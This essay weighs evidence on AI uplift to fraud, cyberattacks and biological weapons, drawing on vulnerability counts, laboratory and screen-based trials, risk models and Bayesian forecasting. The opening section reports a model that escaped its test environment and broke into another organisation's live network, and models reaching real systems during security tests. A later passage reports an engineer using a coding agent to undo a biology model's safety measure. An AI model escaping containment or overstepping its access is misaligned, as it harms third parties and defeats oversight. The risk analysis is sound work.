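Several real cases go beyond simulation. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three:

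- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely.
- In July 2026, in what the report calls the Hugging Face incident, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.
- By mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

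Booz Allen sells cybersecurity to the US government, and its report urges the government to move faster. Its description of these events as a threshold therefore deserves some caution, but the cases themselves are hard to dismiss.

The July case was one of several. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The formula used for fraud starts with the number of offenders. Nobody in these cases was trying to commit a crime, so the formula would put the harm at zero.

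The best evidence on ordinary criminal use comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes the same gap in early November, when the NCSC's head gave that warning. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

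These statements can all be true, because an attacker who would have broken in anyway adds to the count of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total. The NCSC's description of the attacks fits this explanation fairly well. Attackers combined software built for security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They used known weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. But they were faster and more persistent, and their costs were lower, so some of the attacks probably would not have happened without AI.

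### What happened to the exploited share

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which software flaws attackers use, has the clearest numbers on harm, but they are easy to misread.

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) in 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

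Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed the same, the number could have grown. If it had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222, even though the 2026 figure covers less than eleven months.

In fact the share was higher in 2025, and it isn't quite what it sounds like. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains how VulnCheck calculates it:

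share = flaws first listed as exploited in a period ÷ flaws published in that period

The numerator includes flaws of any age, so many of them are not in the denominator. VulnCheck (2026) listed 884 flaws as exploited in 2025, and only 47.7% of them had 2025 catalogue numbers. The share is 1.8% (884 divided by 48,150) if flaws of any age count, and about 0.9% if only those with 2025 numbers do.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share of published flaws that were exploited at 1.9% for the first half of 2025 and 1.4% for the first half of 2026. The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose 45%. The falling share is reassuring, but it stopped falling after June. Published flaws have multiplied since then, and exploitation has kept up with them.

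The counts are more useful than the share. The last column below scales each part-year count to twelve months and rounds to the nearest ten percent, except for the US government's list, where both figures cover the same part of the year.

| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +130% |
| Flaws first listed as exploited (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | +80% |
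| Flaws added to the US government's exploited list | 224 by 27 November | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
| Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | +70% |

The government figures come from *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026), an IT company's count of the official list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Google's come from *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's research. The three counts of exploited vulnerabilities follow different rules and show exploitation growing by about 45% to 80%, which is less than doubling.

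The timing is less certain. VulnCheck had listed 495 flaws by the end of June. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges VulnCheck's list with several others, shows 674 for the first eight months. If VulnCheck's 1,363 follows the same rules, about half of the year's total arrived in the ten weeks after August, when the NCSC noticed more AI-assisted attacks. That would be the strongest sign so far of a sudden rise in harm. But VulnCheck may have added a batch of old cases, or the two totals may not be comparable, so the monthly figures are needed to check whether the rise is real.

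Both numbers in the fraction also depend on who is keeping records. Zero Day Clock shows "Two counts, never one ratio" because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in the software. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also reports that two large cataloguers, one of them VulnCheck, had been filling in old records. A flaw is counted as exploited only if someone saw an attack. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November VulnCheck watched attackers use eight flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and that none was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

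Garrity also checked whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which Garrity considers about the same as the general rate. That comparison mixes the two definitions. The 1.3% follows a particular set of flaws, so it is better compared with the 0.9% of 2025's flaws that were exploited by the end of that year. By that comparison, AI-found flaws look slightly more dangerous. But with only 14 cases, the true figure could easily be between 0.8% and 2.2%, so there may be no difference. The data also cover only flaws that researchers found and reported, so they don't measure how many flaws attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

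### What makes hacking different

A program's maintainer can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas each potential victim of a voice-cloning scam has to learn about the scam separately. This is the best reason to expect AI to help software defenders more than it helps defenders against fraud, and Garrity thinks that for now it does.

But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out an attack. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a widely used product. The product's makers disclosed the flaw, and within a week six separate groups were exploiting it. The median time from a flaw's publication to VulnCheck's listing it as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall may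 reflect a surge in new flaws, which gives attackers more recent ones to choose from.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers gain more from AI for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. The repair figures partly support him. By the time Garrity wrote, Anthropic's project had produced 23,019 findings, but only 126 had become catalogue entries. AI has made flaws easy for both sides to find, but defenders still have to check each finding, write the repair and get it installed. Unlike the well-known bottleneck in fraud, which is on the criminal's side, this one slows the defenders.

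Hackers can also use one flaw against everyone who runs the same program. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR. Attackers began exploiting its flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received catalogue numbers, and VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses in 23 days.

This changes the distribution of harm as well as its size. Suppose a scammer calls 10,000 people and each has a 1% chance of paying. The scammer will get about 100 payments, and almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose 10,000 clinics run the same program, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a way into all of them before anyone repairs it. The expected number of victims per year is again 100, but the actual number is zero in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. A few years without such an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the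 risk was low.

Finally, governments hack to steal information. Their spies do not need couriers, mules or a willing bank to turn it into cash, so the limit that matters most for password thieves does not apply to them. They also have strong reasons to keep their attacks out of any statistics.

### Where the fraud findings held

The expectation that AI would first make familiar work faster and cheaper held up best. The NCSC's account of this autumn's attacks closely resembles descriptions of scammers polishing their messages with ChatGPT. The agency's annual review makes the same forecast for the years ahead. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) predicts that AI will raise attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not change their goals. It is less clear that established offenders will keep gaining the most. A model that can run the whole attack needs little from its user, so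 a beginner's main remaining obstacles would be getting access to such a model without safeguards and knowing what to do with the results.

Limits at later stages applied only to some hackers. A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, still has to collect and launder the money, but spies and attackers who only want to cause damage don't.

The expectation that visible harm would come slowly was right for most of 2026 but may have stopped being right in September. In June, there was decent evidence that fears about Mythos Preview were overblown, since newly exploited flaws had risen only 10% in half a year. By November, anyone who had drawn that conclusion would have had to at least start changing their mind. Fraudsters took up to three years to make chatbots routine. Hackers seem to be moving faster, perhaps because many of them already write software and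 can plug a new model into their existing tools.

Extending the old trend failed outright. A Help Net Security headline projected 66,000 recorded flaws for 2026. In late September, Greig reported a projection of 96,000, and the actual count passed that figure within seven weeks. AISI had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time once, and two models then exceeded the revised trend. The success rate on Zero Energy went from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in the fraud record changed that sharply, so a forecaster who had learned only from fraud would have had no reason to allow for it.

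## Testing the fraud findings on biological weapons

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but biological attacks are so rare that no change in their number could show what AI adds. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from trials, most of which compare people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet. This design is better than that of most fraud trials, but the tasks it measures fall far short of carrying out an attack.

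### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The largest trial took place in summer 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Using a harmless virus, they had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

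| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (P = 0.759, far from statistically significant). Different luck for one or two participants could have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and they calculate that, at the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

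The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Those gains would matter more to someone with a year to work than to participants who had to stop after eight weeks.

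Participants found the models less useful than outsiders might expect. Both groups, with and without AI, named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is consistent with this but adds little evidence. About ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard task with harmless bacteria, some of them with OpenAI's o1 model. The group with AI did slightly better, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found that a model kept telling people to press a red button that the device didn't have.

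### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some readers took Active Site's result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The difference matters because better models would correct bad advice much sooner than they would make up for a user's lack of practical skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one step of the DNA task, choosing the right materials from a list, which people do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong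 materials and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded in the lab, and 12 did.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice what the original count implied (12 of 56). If all 60 had received and followed good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have finished the task, about a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice was a good part of the barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift.

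The trial also found that more than half of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells. This was surprising because growing cells was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge that is hard to learn without a teacher.

### Results on a screen

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people up to 13 hours to solve problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where experts had been tested with only the internet.

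The multiple is measured from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. That could reassure someone who thinks novices can't use AI well, but it also means that people could gain more from the same models just by trusting them at the right moments.

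In a 2025 Anthropic trial, biologists at PhD level scored almost twice as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Published summaries give different scores for that trial, with the best-assisted group scoring from 1.7 to 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings, plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences. No participant produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, reports that in a second trial, on planning a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model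 and credible in practice.

Such trials are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans are easier to test than laboratory work, but a plan that looks good to a grader may still fail in the laboratory.

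Tests of newer models, mostly without human users, have had mixed results. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology benchmarks no longer distinguish one leading model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk. Models are still weak at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge after a one-sentence hint, so they may lack judgement, as novices do.

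Anthropic's judgement has shifted further than the trial results have. It now treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judges that its models can't replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats that judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments, which seems reasonable because the judgement depends so heavily on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

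### The same gap as in fraud, for different reasons

In both fraud and biology, AI has improved what people produce on a screen more than what they achieve in the world. AI-written phishing emails matched those of human experts at a few cents each, yet American losses to business email compromise rose only 3% in two years. The AI Security Institute's fraud test rated answers, not money stolen. In biology, novices using AI were about four times as accurate on a computer and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. Ordinary scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab.

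Physical and social obstacles differ too much to assume that they always slow AI down by about the same amount. A fraud depends on other people, such as the victim, the bank and the money mule, and AI helps mainly with the victim. A novice in a laboratory needs knowledge, manual skill and the judgement to notice a mistake, but doesn't need anyone else's cooperation once they have the materials.

The findings may not last equally long. The shortage of money mules persisted through years of improvement in criminals' software, but the next model release may correct the bad advice that a mid-2025 model gave. Anyone relying on the Active Site trial therefore needs to ask how much of its result came from the quality of the advice and how much from participants' hands-on skill. The reanalysis suggests that a substantial share came from the advice.

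### From a trial result to a yearly risk

A trial measures how many volunteers finish a task, but a government wants to know how likely an epidemic is. Righetti, whose estimates were an earlier example of a risk too small to observe, offers a method for estimating that likelihood from trial results. The method covers a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic, and leaves out states and other kinds of weapon.

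The model multiplies six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, an allowance for those whom police or other obstacles would stop, the share of capable people who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti based these inputs on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey. Most of the central values are below.

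| Input | Today's baseline | If AI passes the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD (150,000) who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates (20 million) who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people (200 million) who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable PhDs who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Capable graduates who would try, per million per year | 0.03 | 0.06 |
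| Other capable people who would try, per million per year | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.05%** |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **2,000** | **14,000** |

To meet the thresholds, a trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel would have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The results come from simulations that draw each input from a range, so multiplying the central values only roughly reproduces them.

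On these figures, AI raises the number of people who could engineer a virus and avoid being stopped from 89,000 to 981,000, or elevenfold. The risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks such people are much less likely to try. The calculation resembles the formula for fraud losses, but it has no term for attempts per offender, because hardly anyone is expected to try twice.

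Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance is very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% at the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower figures, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Nobody can measure the share of capable people who would try. A value of 0.3 per million can't be checked against any record, and doubling or halving it doubles or halves that group's contribution to the risk.

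The Active Site trial alone doesn't quite rule out a gain as large as Righetti's laboratory threshold of 10 percentage points. AI users did 1.4 points worse than internet-only users on the core tasks, so the best estimate is far below the threshold, although the top of the 95% interval is 2.62 times the internet-only rate of 6.6%. That would be about 17%, a gain of roughly 10 points. However, Active Site considers its virus easier to make than influenza.

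### Which features carry over

| Feature | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Willing actors | Enough for a million FBI complaints a year | On Righetti's baseline, about one capable attempt in 130 years |
| Profit | Each success pays | Usually none |
| Practice and feedback | An answer within minutes, and another number to call | Weeks or months of work, perhaps with no sign of what went wrong |
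| Harm per success | From a few dollars to tens of millions | Up to millions of deaths |
| Early failures | Complaints, blocked payments, arrests | Mostly invisible |

*Willing actors.* The table's figure of one attempt in about 130 years comes from dividing the yearly chance of an epidemic (0.15%) by the chance that an attack becomes one (20%), which gives 0.75 attempts per century. With AI past the thresholds, the figure would be one attempt in about 19 years. In fraud, AI first helped people who were already in the trade, and there is no such trade in engineered epidemics. The important question in biology is whether AI gives a few people the ability to cause an epidemic, and fraud statistics provide very little evidence about that.

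Someone who wants to kill strangers isn't trying to make a profit, so neither Herley's rule about gains and costs nor a shortage of couriers gives any protection. Olvera's point that biological weapons are bad weapons may better explain their rarity. That point is about what attackers want, so better scam detectors and stricter banks don't affect it.

*Practice and feedback.* This feature may favour the defender more than any other. A scammer who makes a thousand calls learns which story works. The volunteers in the Active Site trial had a stocked laboratory, unlimited attempts and staff who tested their work, yet only about 6% completed the core tasks. A lone attacker would have to find the materials and do without the tests. But the volunteers worked four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, limits a patient attacker would not face. An AI model that can identify what went wrong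 from a photograph of a failed experiment would supply some of the missing feedback. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image.

The average harm per success is a useful summary for fraud because there are so many cases. It is less useful for engineered epidemics, because almost all the expected harm comes from an event that will probably not happen in any given decade.

Fraud forecasts can be checked every April, when the FBI publishes its figures. A failed attempt to make a virus may leave no trace, so a rise in failures wouldn't act as a warning. Evidence has to come from trials instead of complaints, and each trial is expensive. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site study, wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

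Filters can also catch some biological requests more easily than scammers' requests, because some biological requests are plainly dangerous while scammers' mostly look innocent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, a public one with strong biology safeguards and another that requires vetted access. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, and filters on a commercial service don't apply to an open-weight model.

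### A small change in a tiny probability

Suppose a country loses $20 billion a year to fraud, and AI raises that by 30%. The extra loss is $6 billion a year, and everybody notices it. Suppose also that the country has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that would do $10 trillion of damage, and AI raises that chance to 2 in 1,000.

extra expected loss = (0.002 − 0.001) × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

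The increase in epidemic risk is worse than the increase in fraud, though nobody would see it. A rise of 0.06 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic would be as bad as the whole increase in fraud.

Righetti's estimates give a wider gap. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, while AI probably added no more than about $3 billion to reported American fraud losses in 2025. Stolen money also passes to someone else, whereas a death is a loss with no offsetting gain.

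This kind of arithmetic can justify nearly any conclusion if the probability is a guess. Righetti's estimate of the increase would have to be more than 30 times too high for the true figure to be as low as the fraud losses. An error that large would be absurd for most estimates, but Righetti's own range for the baseline spans a factor of 70. The example therefore doesn't prove that biology is the bigger problem, but it does show that someone who ranks the two risks by visible growth will ignore biology whether or not it deserves attention.

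### How reassuring the null result is

Experts had expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before Active Site had its results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

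The people who find this reassuring have a good case. If specialists overestimated how much AI would help, their fears about attacks probably rested on the same mistake. Many of the forecasters partly agreed. After they saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change was modest given that the result surprised nearly everyone, but it makes sense because the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who were not novices.

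The main objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with problems. The trials fit this only loosely. The PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's trial roughly doubled their scores, while novices' scores rose fourfold on computer-based tasks, but the biologists started from a much higher level. If someone needs a score of 60 to be dangerous, going from 30 to 60 matters and going from 5 to 17 doesn't.

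Righetti's inputs also partly support the objection. At the baseline, PhD biologists are a tiny fraction of the population but account for most of the risk, because a much larger share of them could do the work. Once AI passes the thresholds, most of the risk comes from graduates in other subjects. Which group to test therefore depends on how good the models are, but both laboratory trials tested only novices, not specialists or people with some training in biology.

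A newer argument is that the trials tested the wrong kind of AI. The Active Site volunteers asked a chatbot for advice. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black look at agents that write and run software. They describe how an AI engineer with no background in biology used one to undo a safety measure in a specialised biology model in a single weekend. They think the practical danger was low because better tools were already public. They also had no control group, and the engineer had help from published work that earlier researchers lacked.

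They are also unsure whether software is the real limit. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, probably cost about $1 million to train, but its training data cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If dangerous biology models need data that doesn't exist yet, easier coding changes little, much as free passwords changed little for thieves who were short of money mules. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but that new datasets could ease it.

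The null result is best supported for unskilled people using the chatbots of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about trained people or agents, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect that even novices would do better now. The forecasters expected little change. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat instead found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without.

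## Deciding how much fraud evidence should change a forecast

The forecasters in the virus study changed their outbreak estimates only modestly after a trial in the field they were forecasting. Using fraud evidence to forecast hacking or biological attacks is harder, because the evidence comes from a different crime. The fraud record suggests that couriers, banks and wary victims can limit the harm for years after AI becomes useful to criminals. How much this should lower a forecast in another domain depends on how closely that domain resembles fraud, and on what the fraud record would have looked like if the fears were justified.

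### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a spectrum of how reliable reference classes are. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For a country leaving the eurozone, which had never happened, a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency, and each might give a different estimate.

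In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the reference class problem, in which an event belongs to many classes and its probability depends on which one the forecaster picks. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that relying on personal judgement instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, because judgement has its own version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as something people construct using models. On this view, there is no true class to discover, though forecasters still have to defend the one they choose.

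The choice of reference class can greatly change a forecast. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several classes on the question of whether advanced AI will cause human extinction by 2070 and got answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Righetti had the same problem when estimating how often a capable attacker would overcome the practical obstacles to a biological attack. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War at least injured the target (6%), while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78%). Righetti treated these rates as outer limits and chose values between them.

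Forecasters may want to use fraud as a reference class because they can check a prediction against a million complaints. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that large numbers help with many similar predictions made together, but that statistics alone can't settle the right class for a single event. Data on a million frauds can therefore help a lot in forecasting the next thousand and still leave open whether an engineered epidemic belongs in the same class.

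Fraud evidence should change a forecast only if an explanation connects the two. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past AI incidents to judge new products, finds that an old incident is useful when someone can explain why the same failure could happen in the new setting. For fraud, this means asking what limited losses and whether it would also limit a different offender.

### Weighing the fraud record

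Bayes' rule shows how much such a comparison should count. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster is considering some other kind of misuse and gives even odds to two views of it:

- Bottlenecks hold harm back, so better AI leads to little extra harm for years.
- Harm soon follows ability, so damage rises within months of AI becoming good enough.

The forecaster then asks how likely the fraud record would be under each view. AI probably added between 1% and 14% to reported American losses in 2025, three years after ChatGPT. That is roughly what someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect. It would surprise someone who expects harm to follow quickly, but not greatly, since the top of the range is about $3 billion. Say the record has a probability of 0.7 under the bottleneck view and 0.3 under the other. If the other domain works exactly like fraud, then

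new odds = old odds × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 70 to 30

Now suppose there is only a 40% chance that the other domain works like fraud. If it doesn't, the record is equally likely under both views, with a probability of 0.5. The forecaster averages the two possibilities:

bottlenecks: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

harm soon follows: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42

The odds are now 58 to 42, so a modest doubt about relevance has removed more than half of the change. The table shows how strongly the forecaster should believe in bottlenecks at other levels of relevance. It also shows the result if the fraud record were conclusive, meaning certain under one view and impossible under the other.

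| Chance that the other domain works like fraud | Belief in bottlenecks, record as above | Belief in bottlenecks, conclusive record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 40% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% | 52% | 55% |

If fraud evidence is 10% relevant, even perfect knowledge of fraud would move the forecast only from 50% to 55%. Someone worried about biological misuse will therefore usually learn more by checking whether biology shares fraud's bottlenecks than by waiting for another year of FBI complaint data.

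To turn these beliefs into a forecast, suppose the chance of a serious attack within five years is 5% if bottlenecks hold and 20% if harm soon follows ability. If the two views are equally likely, the forecast is 12.5%. It falls to 11.3% at odds of 58 to 42 in favor of bottlenecks holding, and to 9.5% at 70 to 30. Evidence of this kind should change the forecast only a little.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Slow growth in business email compromise, patchy AI adoption on forums and small losses to family-distress calls partly reflect the same criminals and the same banks, so treating them as three independent pieces of evidence would give them too much weight. A forecaster who started at even odds because fraud had been slow would also be double-counting if they adjusted the forecast for that record again.

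### What a quiet record shows

Forecasters at least have cases of fraud to study, whereas for engineered epidemics the evidence is that none has happened, which often reassures people more than it should.

Surgeons have a rule for complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain that if none has occurred in *n* operations, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The 3 comes from asking which probability *p* would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

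(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The same reasoning works for the yearly rate of an event, even over a few years. Four years without an event give an upper limit of 0.75 events a year. Hardly anyone expects engineered epidemics that often, so four years without one rule out almost none of the rates people consider plausible. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without one.

There are enough fraud cases that finding no AI use in a sample can be informative. If investigators examined 10,000 frauds and found no AI use, they could estimate that the share using AI was below 0.03%. Chance alone would change the FBI's count of 22,364 AI-related complaints by only about 1% from one year to the next. The uncertainty in that count comes from what counts as "AI-related", and a larger number of complaints wouldn't reduce it.

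An upper limit also makes a bad estimate. Using three epidemics every four years as the expected rate, with the 2.5 million deaths each that Righetti assumes, would imply nearly two million deaths a year. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits like this can backfire when used in later decisions. They argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommend starting from everything already known and carrying the full uncertainty through to the decision.

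Righetti's model offers such a starting point. Four quiet years would be 99.4% likely at today's yearly rate of 0.15%, and 96.1% likely at the 1.0% that Righetti expects if AI passes the thresholds. Someone who began at even odds between the two rates would then favor the lower one by about 51 to 49. Reaching 70 to 30, the result of the fully relevant fraud record, would take about 99 quiet years.

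The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the starting estimate, which is hard to check. AI as Normal Technology illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone noticing.

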